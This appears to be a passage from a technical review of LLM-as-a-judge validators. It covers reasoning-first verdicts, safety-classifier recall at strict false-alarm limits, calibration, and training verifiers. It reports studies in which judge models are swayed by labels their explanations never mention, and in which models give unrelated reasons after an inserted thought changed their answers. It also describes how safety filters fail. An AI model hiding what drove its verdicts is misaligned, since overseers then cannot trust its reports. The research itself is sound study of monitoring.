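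The usual remedy for random verdicts, always taking the likelier verdict at the last step, also stops working when the validator gives reasons first. With this remedy, the verdict-only validator answers "valid" every time, but the reasons-first validator's verdicts still differ in 48% of pairs of runs, because the verdict depends mainly on the reasons, which are still chosen at random. Removing the randomness from the reasons as well would only hide one of the two lines of reasoning.

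A chart of the validator's probabilities across many items can't show whether giving reasons resolves real doubts or pushes each verdict to an extreme at random. If 60 of 100 similar items are valid, and the model gives reasons and then assigns 0.98 to those 60 and 0.02 to the rest, its verdicts are accurate and stable. The chart would look about the same if each item had a 60% chance of getting 0.98 and otherwise got 0.02, but those verdicts would often change between runs. Repeated runs with fresh reasons would distinguish the two cases, and trusted labels would then show whether the stable verdicts are correct.

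### Narrower score distributions

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench and found that the judges' score distributions became narrower when the judges wrote reasons first. Taking the mean score worked better than taking the most likely one in every kind of evaluation they tried, but the narrowing reduced this advantage. When the mean was used, the judges did better without reasons in 30 of 40 scoring cases.

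For example, if reasons raise the probability of a 4 to 0.97 for both answers above, with the remaining 0.03 on a 5 for A and on a 3 for B, the means are 4.03 and 3.97. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.70 to 0.06, and slightly different reasons could reverse the order.

The figure of 30 out of 40 counts wins but doesn't measure their size. The cases also share judges and test questions, so they are much weaker evidence than 40 independent experiments. Still, the result complicates Chiang and Lee's early finding that reasons improve agreement with human scores. Chiang and Lee compared averages of 20 sampled ratings from one older model, whereas Wang, Zhang and Choi read the probabilities directly. A developer who can read the probabilities may gain less from asking for reasons when scoring answers one at a time.

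In pairwise ranking, by contrast, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasons tended to help, especially with small models. This may be because asking for reasons loses less information from the model's probability distribution when it chooses between two answers than when it gives a score on a scale, while comparing answers takes more work. Small models may also rely more on the order of the answers when they choose without reasoning first. In the order-swap test in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, for example, Llama 3.1 8B was far less consistent without reasons.

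The scoring result has an important limit, because Wang, Zhang and Choi generated only one line of reasons for each item. They took the most likely token at every step and read the score distribution at the end. In the example with "valid" and "invalid", this method would give either 0.98 or 0.02 and miss the other line. So they compared the whole verdict-only distribution with only part of the reasons-first distribution.

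### Would averaging over several lines restore the lost information?

In principle, the average of the final probabilities from many reasoned runs approaches the overall chance, 0.596 in the example. But it converges slowly: the standard error is still about 0.15 after ten runs, while one verdict-only call gives 0.60 directly. Averaging reasoned runs is therefore worthwhile only if the reasons also make the average more accurate.

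Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested the averaging, but without a verdict-only control. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer among four. GPT-5.4, with its built-in reasoning off, wrote a short explanation of each answer and then scored it from 1 to 10. A question counted as correct only if the right answer alone had the highest score. Accuracy was 71.7% with one run per answer and 81.5% with the mean of eight runs. Three runs were enough for about 70% of that gain. Eight runs cost five times as much as one, rather than eight times, because the provider charges for the input only once.

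Much of the gain may have come just from breaking ties, which fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5% and always counted as errors. Choosing randomly between the tied answers could have raised single-run accuracy by up to 10 points. Averaging is still useful to a developer who has to pick one answer, but a finer scale or the mean of the score probabilities might also separate tied answers, with less computation.

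The spread of the eight scores was a weak guide to error. When Lail and Markham used it to tell wrong verdicts from right ones, the AUROC was only about 0.60. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a wider spread than a randomly chosen right one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Many wrong verdicts came from runs that agreed with each other, as one would expect if most of a validator's errors are stable.

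*Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) also supports averaging repeated scores, which it treats as a way to recover probability information that a single score leaves out. It found no clear advantage for reasoning models in rating research papers, and some of them repeated the same points at great length without making progress.

Averages work for scores, but people usually settle preferences by majority vote, which discards the margin, so five votes to four and nine votes to none produce the same winner. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that validators with built-in reasoning are noisy on a single run and that common voting rules behave inconsistently when ties are allowed. Their method uses the full count of votes for each answer and for a tie, because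 a narrow split "is not the same as a strong consensus", as the paper's lay summary puts it.

Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o comes closest to a direct answer. Scores averaged over five runs agreed with human scores at least about as well with reasons as without, so averaging seems to remove the disadvantage of giving reasons that Wang, Zhang and Choi found, at least for that model. But an average of five sampled scores only roughly approximates the exact verdict-only mean, and a fair test would compare that exact mean with an average over many lines of reasoning.

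### Recall when false alarms are expensive

Overall accuracy is the wrong target for some validators. If a safety filter checks every message to a chatbot and wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless ones, users will leave. The operator therefore sets a limit on false alarms and tries to catch as many harmful messages as possible within it.

Verdict probabilities make this possible. By default, the filter flags a message when the probability of "unsafe" is above 0.5. The operator can raise this threshold until it flags no more than 1% of the safe messages in a labelled sample. The share of unsafe messages still above the threshold is the recall at a 1% false positive rate. ("Recall" is another name for the true positive rate.)

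Chegini and colleagues measured it on nine collections of safe and unsafe text and on six collections of answers that either did or didn't match a source document. The second task, which they call hallucination detection, is the same kind of check as the one on the chatbot's interest-rate reply. They used ordinary models with and without a request for reasons, reasoning models with their reasoning on and off, and models that developers had trained for these tasks. Two of the trained models, a safety classifier built on Llama 3 8B and a hallucination detector called Lynx 8B, had these average results:

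| Measure | Safety: with reasoning | Safety: without | Hallucination: with reasoning | Hallucination: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Recall at 3% false positives | 32.2% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

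On a service that receives 10,000 safe and 500 unsafe messages a day, the safety classifier with reasoning would catch about 385 of the unsafe messages at its default threshold but block 1,530 safe ones. If the operator allowed only 100 false alarms a day, the classifier would catch 69 unsafe messages with reasoning and 200 without it.

This classifier is the extreme case. Average recall at 1% was lower with reasoning in all 19 combinations of model and task, by 1 to 26 points, with a median of 12. Training widened the gap for the same Llama model, which before training had a recall of 29.5% with reasons and 31.8% without.

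The accuracy gains were less consistent than the losses in recall. Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations. On safety, however, the gain was under 3 points for every model except the smallest and the trained one, and two models became less accurate. The gains were larger on hallucination detection, especially when the check involved numbers. With reasoning, QwQ-32B's accuracy on answers about company finances rose from 60.2% to 89.5%.

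Summary measures can miss such reversals entirely. Reasoning raised Lynx 8B's AUROC from 0.843 to 0.876 while lowering its recall at 1%. AUROC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% contributes almost nothing to it. *Auditing the Judge* proves a similar result for human review. If people can check a share $m$ of a model's answers, starting with those that have the lowest confidence scores, and find a share $R_m$ of the errors, then

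$$\int_0^1 R_m\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of answers that are wrong. A budget for reviewing 80% of answers counts for as much in this average as a budget for 5%, although few organizations could afford the first.

### How errors become confident

With reasoning on, most of the trained safety classifier's probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when it was wrong. With reasoning off, more of them were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the errors were less confident. Chegini and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes errors so confident that a strict threshold can't separate them from correct verdicts.

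Extreme probabilities alone can't lower recall at a fixed false positive rate, because only the order of the messages matters. If every probability above 0.5 moved closer to 1 and the order stayed the same, the operator would raise the threshold and catch the same messages. Recall falls because some safe messages move above unsafe ones in the ranking.

Random variation in the reasons the model gives could produce this reordering. If the classifier, answering directly, gave each of 1,000 safe messages a 0.10 probability of "unsafe", an operator could set the threshold at 0.20 and wrongly flag none of them. If the classifier gave reasons first, and one line of reasoning in ten ended at 0.98, about 100 of those messages would reach 0.98 on any given run. To avoid flagging them, the operator would have to set the threshold above 0.98, and would then miss most of the unsafe messages too. If this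 explanation is right, averaging several reasoned runs should recover much of the lost recall. Chegini and colleagues scored each item after only one line of reasoning, so they did not test this.

They did trace how the probabilities changed within a line. They cut the reasoning off after each token, added the unfinished answer, and read the probability of each verdict. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average probability of "unsafe" across all the items that a model wrongly flagged also rose steadily.

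Part of that average rise comes from selection, because an item counted as wrongly flagged only if it ended above 0.5, so any that started lower had to rise. The curves show that confidence in wrong verdicts rises as the model writes, but they don't show that reasoning causes more errors. With Llama 8B on safety, reasoning led to fewer false flags. The model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered directly, and reasoning corrected 705 of those and introduced 63 new ones. Overall accuracy still fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so the model must also have missed more unsafe items.

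Reasoning can help even at a strict threshold if the validator raises few false alarms at the default one. On CovidQA, a set of questions about medical papers, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of faithful answers, its recall was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

Results at the 1% false-alarm limit also depend on very few items. In a collection with 300 safe texts, the limit allows three false alarms, so four confident errors on safe texts can sharply lower recall. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, the trained safety classifier's recall at this limit was 78.2% without reasoning and zero with it. Yet with reasoning at the default threshold, it caught 97.4% of the unsafe items. Wrong labels could also lower recall. If a few items labelled "safe" are really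 unsafe, a validator that confidently flags them will be counted as wrong.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer without access to token probabilities can ask the validator to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B on the safety collections and compared the stated numbers with the token probabilities from the same prompt.

| Source of the confidence score | Recall at 1% without reasoning | Recall at 1% with reasoning |
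|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the validator's stated confidence but made its token probabilities worse. With reasoning, the two were almost equally good, but both were far behind token probabilities without reasoning. Stated confidence had zero recall on five of the nine collections without reasoning and on four with it.

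The two kinds of score ranked items similarly overall, so the zeros probably come from how coarse the stated numbers are. If 3% of the safe messages get a stated 100% confidence of being unsafe, no threshold can flag only 1% of them, and an operator who must stay within that 1% limit has to flag nothing.

Other research looks at calibration, which is whether confidence matches the chance of being right. A validator is well calibrated if 70% of the verdicts to which it assigns 0.7 are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

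$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers. Calibration differs from both stability and ranking. A validator that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in finding its errors.

Studies disagree about how reasoning affects calibration. Chegini and colleagues cite two from 2025. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improves calibration on average, while Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models are often overconfident and sometimes get worse as they reason more deeply. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after solving a problem. Confidence was often better calibrated afterwards, but on logic problems Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472. Its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, meaning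 its confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence changed less on factual questions. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can inflate confidence faster than it improves correctness, mainly in small models on problems designed to mislead, and warns against treating this as a general law.

These two studies tested models on their own answers, not on other people's work. Logic problems with a tempting wrong answer may well resemble the checks where a validator's first sentence leads it to the wrong verdict, but that is an inference from a different task.

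### Combining verdicts made with and without reasons

Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to answer "unsafe" only when it was at least a certain percentage sure. With reasoning on, asking for 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% from 21.5% to 40.1% on one collection of chatbot messages, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The second remedy worked better. They ran the check both ways and averaged the two probabilities. Suppose the reasoned run gives both a harmless and a harmful message a 0.98 probability of being unsafe, while the direct run gives them 0.10 and 0.70. The averages are 0.54 and 0.84, and a threshold between them separates the two again. These are the averages over the nine safety collections for the five ordinary models:

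| Model | Accuracy: with reasons | Without | Combined | Recall at 1%: with reasons | Without | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 67.2% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama 8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 79.2% | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 81.8% | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 82.2% | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

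The combined score's accuracy was at most one point below that of the better format, and its recall was at most about three points below. On CovidQA, where QwQ-32B did better with reasoning, combining raised recall further, from 70.6% to 79.2%.

For a developer who already generates reasons, the direct run adds little computation, since it needs only one more pass over the input and one output token. The developer has to set a new threshold for the averaged score, using many acceptable items. Even with 1,000, if the measured false positive rate is 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

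Chegini and colleagues did not report the average of two reasoned runs as a control, so some of the improvement may come from averaging any two runs. If most of the confident errors come from random variation in the reasons, a second reasoned run would often contradict the first and expose them, but if the model makes the same mistake whenever it reasons, only the direct run can help.

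## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

A validator checking the chatbot's interest-rate reply might write that the document has 4.5% and the reply has 5%, so the reply is unsupported. The facts are right, and the correct verdict follows from them. But that doesn't show how the model reached the verdict, because it could have written the same sentences in at least three situations.

The comparison may have determined the verdict. If so, a validator that misread the document as 5% would have passed the reply. Or the model may have been likely to answer "unsupported" from the start and written the comparison to justify it. Or a cue that the model never mentions, such as a note in the prompt that a trainee wrote the reply, may have led it both to look for a fault and to reject the reply. These explanations can also combine, as when a cue biases the reasons and the reasons then determine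 the verdict.

Comparing verdicts with and without reasoning partly shows whether reasoning affects the verdict. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, built-in reasoning changed far more verdicts on subtle chat comparisons than on ordinary chat, so at least on hard items, it can do more than justify an initial answer. Confidence also rises during reasoning, but that could happen whether the model is working out an answer or justifying one it already had.

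### Stable verdicts with changing reasons

Another approach is to repeat a check and see whether the reasons and the verdict vary together. Shergadwala (2026) did this in *The Stability Trap* with two simulated human-resources tools, one that drafts performance reviews and one that writes career vision statements. Four models produced 320 texts from invented employee profiles, then judged every text against a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 90 times each at a temperature of 0. The prompt used a reasons-first format, with a brief justification before each answer.

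Verdict stability was the share of runs that gave the same answer to a question. Its average ranged from 99.3% to 99.99% across the four checklists (an objective and a subjective one for each tool).

To score the stability of the reasons, Shergadwala first reduced each justification to its core, which was a number, a quotation or a short assertion, depending on the question. An embedding model turned these into lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar, and a clustering program grouped the near-identical ones. The score is the share of the $N$ runs that fall in the largest group, $C_{\text{dominant}}$:

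$$R_{\text{stab}} = 100 \times \frac{|C_{\text{dominant}}|}{N}$$

Some checks had far more stable reasons than others:

| Check | Core of the justification | Stability of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | Number | 19% |
| Vision statement keeps to its word limit | Number | 30% |
| Vision statement feels action-oriented | Assertion | 35% |
| Review avoids absolute terms such as "always" | Assertion | 47% |
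| Review has a constructive tone | Assertion | 71% |
| Headline is a punchy slogan | Assertion | 83% |
| Statement includes at least two of the listed skills | Quotation | 92% |
| Growth section opens with the required phrase | Quotation | 99% |

When the model checked the review's word limit, its most common word count appeared in only about 17 of the 90 runs on average. Reasons were most stable where the model had to find a specific string in the text. Badshah and Sajjad had found the same split between verdicts and explanations in five repeated runs, though they gave an example but no rates.

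Some of this variation is harmless. To show that a statement is action-oriented, a model might cite "transform" on one run and "lead" on the next. Both words can be in the text, and a person asked twice might do the same. The scoring also exaggerates the variation in assertions, because Shergadwala set the clustering threshold strictly enough to separate "155" from "156". At that setting, two wordings of the same point can easily end up in different groups.

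Word counts that differ between runs, such as 185 and 192 for the same text, can't both be correct, even though the verdict may be right every time. The model could still have based its verdict on a false count, since either number is under the limit and would justify a "yes". Or it may have had a rough impression that the text was short enough and supplied a number to fit. If the model counted 205 words in another run, which is over the limit, and still answered "yes", the count had no bearing on that verdict.

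Repeated runs rarely supply such a case, because they sample only the reasons the model tends to write. If those reasons all support the same verdict, the verdict will be stable whether or not it depends on them. It will also be stable if the validator approves nearly everything, and Shergadwala did not measure accuracy. Testing whether the verdict depends on the reasons requires changing the reasons.

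### Inserting a reason

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, changed models' reasoning directly, though the models were writing lists, not validating. They wrote 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", each with one item that the models nearly always included (here, Einstein). They then inserted into the model's built-in reasoning a thought, worded as the model's own, that it should leave that item out.

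The thought came with either a plausible justification (for Einstein, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name) or an extreme one (that the model hated humans). After the model wrote its list, the researchers asked it why the item was missing and counted how often its answer gave the inserted reason.

| Model | Item included: no insertion | Plausible reason | Extreme reason | Reason admitted: plausible | Extreme |
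|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, so what a model writes before answering can matter. The later explanations were much less informative, because models often gave an unrelated reason, such as that Einstein did his main work too early in the century. Qwen3-235B was the exception and reported the plausible reason about 71% of the time.

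A validator might respond differently, because its reasons are mostly claims about the work, whereas the inserted thought was an instruction ("I should avoid Einstein"). A closer test would change "the reply has 5%" to "the reply has 4.5%" in the middle of the validator's reasons and let it finish. The validator could also correct the error by looking back at the document, while a model listing great scientists has no right answer to check against.

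The low rates of admission may also be partly due to the models' instructions. In the sample conversations that Hao and colleagues print, the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) tells the model that its reasoning is private, so a model that doesn't mention the inserted thought may be following that instruction. When they put a similar instruction in the user's message instead, in a single case study, DeepSeek-R1 gave it as the reason for the omission.

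Still, the experiment shows that the explanation a reasoning model gives after answering can disagree with the reasoning that shaped its answer. Many validators with built-in reasoning show users only the explanation.

### Cues that the explanation leaves out

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about cues that validators use but don't mention. Six models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt gave invented labels, such as a date of 1950 for one answer and 2025 for the other. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

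They measured how much more often a model picked the first text when it had one label than when it had the other. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this figure, so the share of individual verdicts that changed may be higher. They also counted how often the explanations referred to the label. These are some of the results:

| Labels | Model and texts | Shift | Explanations that refer to the label |
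|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 points | 0% |
| New or old | GPT-4o, factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| New or old | Qwen3-235B, factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B, stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B, factual answers | 3 points | 46% |

In the first two rows, the label changed many verdicts, but none of the explanations mentioned it. In the last row, nearly half of the explanations mentioned the label, but it hardly affected the verdicts. So an auditor can't tell whether a cue affected the verdicts by checking whether the explanations mention it.

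The date is arguably relevant to a factual question, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated, but then the validator should give the date as a reason. It is harder to see why being recent should make a story better, yet Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on stories.

The output format put the choice before the reason, so these explanations could not have produced the verdicts. The experiment shows that explanations written after a choice are a poor record of what influenced it. It does not show whether the same models would have been less swayed, or would have acknowledged the influence more often, if they had written their reasons first. *The Silent Judge*, an earlier paper by three members of the group (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), found no acknowledgment of the labels. Its main GPT-4o figures are the same as those in the later paper, so it adds little independent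 support.

### Changing labels on near-equal summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran a wider set of interventions on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, each model compared two summaries of a document, both written by the same language model, so the summaries differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

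The texts stayed fixed while the labels changed. The models saw no labels, labels that presented summary 1 as the work of an LLM and summary 2 as the work of an older extractive program, the same labels swapped, or "placebo" badges that sounded credible but carried no information. There were also three ways of judging. A direct prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. A criteria prompt told the model to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. An "evidence lock", which the next part of this section describes, made the model write its evidence before scoring. These are averages over the five models, calculated from the raw counts:

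| Labels shown | Direct: chose summary 1 | Criteria: chose summary 1 | Criteria: tie | Evidence lock: chose summary 1 | Evidence lock: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 14.5% | 76.3% | 5.4% | 89.3% |
| Original | 92.2% | 78.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% | 88.7% |
| Swapped | 86.2% | 78.1% | 14.0% | 5.7% | 88.7% |
| Placebo | 75.8% | 57.7% | 15.8% | 5.9% | 88.6% |

With the criteria prompt, adding labels of any kind cut the share of comparisons the models judged to be ties from 76% to about 15%, although the summaries had not changed.

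The meaning of the labels probably affected the models' choices less than Tapwal and colleagues suggest. If the models had favoured whichever summary was labelled as an LLM's, swapping the labels should have moved their choices to summary 2, but they mostly kept choosing summary 1. The labels may have brought out a preference for the first position, although the paper describes the order as randomized.

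A similar problem affects another of their tests, in which the models judged with swapped labels and were then given the true ones. They revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the direct prompt, 76% to 82% with the criteria prompt and 5% to 22% with the evidence lock. With the direct prompt, Mistral 7B revised 76% of its verdicts after the correction, even though it had picked summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs under both the original and the swapped labels. Being told that something was wrong may have been enough to make it change its verdicts.

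The paper's results on explanations are harder to use. When the verdict stayed the same, explanations given with and without labels differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, that would require a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower. Two texts on the same subject normally have a positive similarity, so the reported figures probably measure something else. The comparison also lacks a control for how much explanations change after a harmless edit to the prompt.

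Two tests that altered style show the clearest link between a cue and the explanations. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text in the first test and made its tone more assertive in the second. The padding should have counted against the summary on conciseness, but it moved 4% to 11% of direct verdicts towards the longer summary, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the cue, for instance by treating length as detail.

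The criteria prompt made this worse, with 9% to 14% of verdicts moving towards the padded summary. Criteria such as completeness may give a model more ways to credit padding. But this is weak evidence against reasoning before a verdict, because the printed prompt asks for the verdict first and the explanation second, even though Tapwal and colleagues describe it as a structured chain of thought.

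### Fixing the evidence before scoring

The evidence lock, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. For each summary and criterion, the model writes a short note with a supporting quotation. It gives no verdict yet, and it can't edit the notes later.
2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. It adds up the scores to get a verdict and justifies that verdict from the notes.

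Locking the evidence stops a model from choosing a winner and then rewriting the evidence to fit that choice. In the tests, the lock almost eliminated the effect of labels on verdicts, and padding or an assertive tone changed no more than 2% of verdicts.

Most of that stability came from declaring ties. A tie is usually the right answer for near-equal summaries, so the lock was also more accurate here than the direct prompt, which never declared one. But a validator that called every pair a tie would have done even better on all these tests. The most important experiment for a developer would test whether the lock still finds the better summary when the two differ clearly in quality. Tapwal and colleagues did compare LLM summaries with much weaker extractive ones, and the models nearly always chose the LLM summary, but the paper doesn't specify which judging method they used. The totals may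 also hide small differences, since whole-number scores on four criteria can easily add up to the same figure.

The lock is an incomplete safeguard for two reasons. The labels are in the prompt when the model writes the notes, so they can still affect which passages it quotes. In the printed version, the summaries also remain in the prompt, so the model can still use them despite the instruction to "use only the notes". A stricter design would remove the labels and send only the notes to a second call for scoring. The verdict would then have to come from the notes, and a developer could test how it depends on them by changing one note and scoring again. However, anything the notes missed could no longer affect the verdict.

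### What an auditor can do with the reasons

An auditor can treat stated reasons as a list of claims to check. If the validator wrote that the document has 4.5% and the reply has 5%, an auditor who confirms both figures has their own grounds for rejecting the reply, whether or not the stated reason produced the validator's verdict. Quotations are especially useful because a simple text search can confirm them. For word counts and file formats, Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code instead of a language model, because code gives the same correct result every time.

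Checking the stated reasons works best when one fact is enough to settle the verdict. It works much less well when a model has to choose between two decent essays, because the model can nearly always find something true to praise in whichever one it picked. An auditor who confirms that the winning essay is "vivid and well organized" has learned little about whether it is better than the other.

When a validator gives a false reason, the item is worth rechecking, but the verdict may still be right, as the word counts show. An explanation from one run also doesn't show what the validator would have written on the next. If a rejected job applicant asks why they failed an automated check, the recorded reason may be one of several that the validator could have given for the same result, so the company doesn't know enough to present it as the reason for the decision.

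Reading explanations is also a poor way to find bias. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labeled as dating from 2025 and 42% when it was labeled as dating from 1950. An auditor could have read all 200 explanations without seeing any mention of the dates. Swapping the labels and counting the verdicts revealed the bias.

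## Training validators on reasons as well as verdicts

A developer with a few thousand labelled examples can train a model to check work instead of relying on a prompt. The safety classifier that lost so much recall when it reasoned before giving its verdict was trained this way. The developer has to decide whether to train the model on verdicts alone or on reasons too.

### Three training objectives

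Let $x$ be the item to check, such as the customer's question, the company document and the chatbot's reply. Let $v^*$ be the trusted verdict and $p_\theta$ the probabilities given by a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training on labels alone minimizes

$$L_{\text{labels}} = -\log p_\theta(v^* \mid x)$$

If the right verdict is "unsupported", the loss is 0.51 when the model gives that verdict a probability of 0.60 and 0.01 when it gives it 0.99. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. The finished validator writes only its verdict.

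To train on written reasons as well, the developer adds a text of reasons $r$ to each example:

$$L_{\text{reasons}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(v^* \mid x, r)$$

The first term of the loss trains the model to reproduce the reasons token by token, and the second trains it to give the right verdict after them. If the reasons are 300 tokens long and the verdict is one token, nearly all of this training goes toward writing reasons, so their quality matters a lot.

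Reinforcement learning needs no written reasons. The model writes its own reasons and a verdict $v$, and training maximizes the expected reward:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(r,v)\sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(v)\right], \qquad R(v) = \begin{cases} +1 & v = v^* \\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) and *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) both use this reward. The model makes several attempts at each item, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. If six of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.5, so each right attempt is 0.5 above average and each wrong one is 1.5 below. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the item. The reward depends only on the verdict, but it makes every token in the attempt more or less likely, including the tokens of bad reasons that happened to precede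 a right verdict.

### Writing the reasons and filtering them

People can write reasons for training, but slowly and at great cost. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, had a model write them for solutions to school maths problems:

1. Gemini 1.0 Pro received a problem, a solution to check, and a reference solution with the correct final answer. It checked the solution step by step and answered "Yes" or "No".
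2. The researchers discarded every text whose verdict disagreed with the known label.
3. They removed the reference solution and trained smaller Gemma models on the remaining texts, so that the models learned to check solutions without one.

The reference solution is there because the filter is weak. With only two possible verdicts, a worthless line of reasoning still reaches the right one half the time. Suppose a share $s$ of the generated texts are sound and always reach the right verdict, while the rest amount to guesses. The share of bad texts among those that pass the filter is

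$$\frac{(1-s)/2}{s + (1-s)/2} = \frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

Suppose a training set keeps only reasons that end in the correct verdict, and that sound reasons always do so while bad ones do so half the time. If 60% of the reasons are sound before filtering, a quarter of the reasons in the training set will be bad. If a reference solution raises that 60% to 90%, the bad share falls to about 5%. Zhang and colleagues found that verifiers trained on reasons written with a reference solution were substantially better.

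Chen and colleagues gave a stronger model, such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two answers and the label, and asked it to explain why the preferred answer was better. The explanations used for training therefore all support the right verdict, but they justify a verdict the stronger model was given. The trained model has to write similar explanations before it reaches a verdict.

### What *Generative Verifiers* found

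In one test problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services, and the task is to calculate how much he saves. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, but the proposed solution counted only one of them. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues had trained on labels alone gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. A verifier trained on reasons checked each step, found the missing subscription, and gave the solution an average probability of 0.0015 over 32 runs.

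The main test was whether a verifier could pick a correct solution from several candidates. The paper's headline results include a rise in the share of GSM8K problems solved, from 73% for the solution-writing model alone to 93.4% with a verifier. Any reasonable verifier would improve on the 73%. The results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, allow a better comparison. All the verifiers had trained only on school maths.

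| Maths questions | No verifier | Classifier trained on labels | Trained on reasons, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

On abstract algebra, the classifier accounts for 12.1 of the 15.6 points gained, and reasons and voting together add the other 3.5. This added gain grows with difficulty, as expected if reasons help most on checks with many steps. But the college and algebra sets have only 100 questions each, so the gaps there amount to three or four questions.

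The last column combines three changes. One is that the verifier gives its verdict as an ordinary "Yes" or "No" token, whereas the classifier outputs a number from a specially trained slot. Zhang and colleagues tested this change alone and found the token verifier about as good as the classifier or slightly better. Adding reasons improved the token verifier substantially further. The largest gains were on two puzzles, sorting words and joining their last letters, where the verifier came close to a perfect one. But for those puzzles, a program had written flawless reasons for the training data, which is impossible for most work that validators check.

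The third change is voting. The score is the average probability of "Yes" after $K$ separately written lines of reasoning:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, r_i)$$

On GSM8K, averaging just two sampled runs beat one run without random sampling, and accuracy kept rising with more votes. On the college questions, a single line of reasoning could beat the classifier even without voting. Voting matters more when the runs disagree. For one wrong solution to a harder algebra problem, the average over 32 runs was 0.438, which is below 0.5, so the vote rejected the solution. A single run could easily have passed it, and the classifier gave it 0.827.

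The verifier trained on reasons outperformed the classifier at 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. Training on several sets of reasons for each solution also helped, perhaps because errors in any one set then had less influence. However, it made the comparison less even, because the verifier saw more training text per labelled solution than the classifier did.

### Reasoning judges trained in 2025

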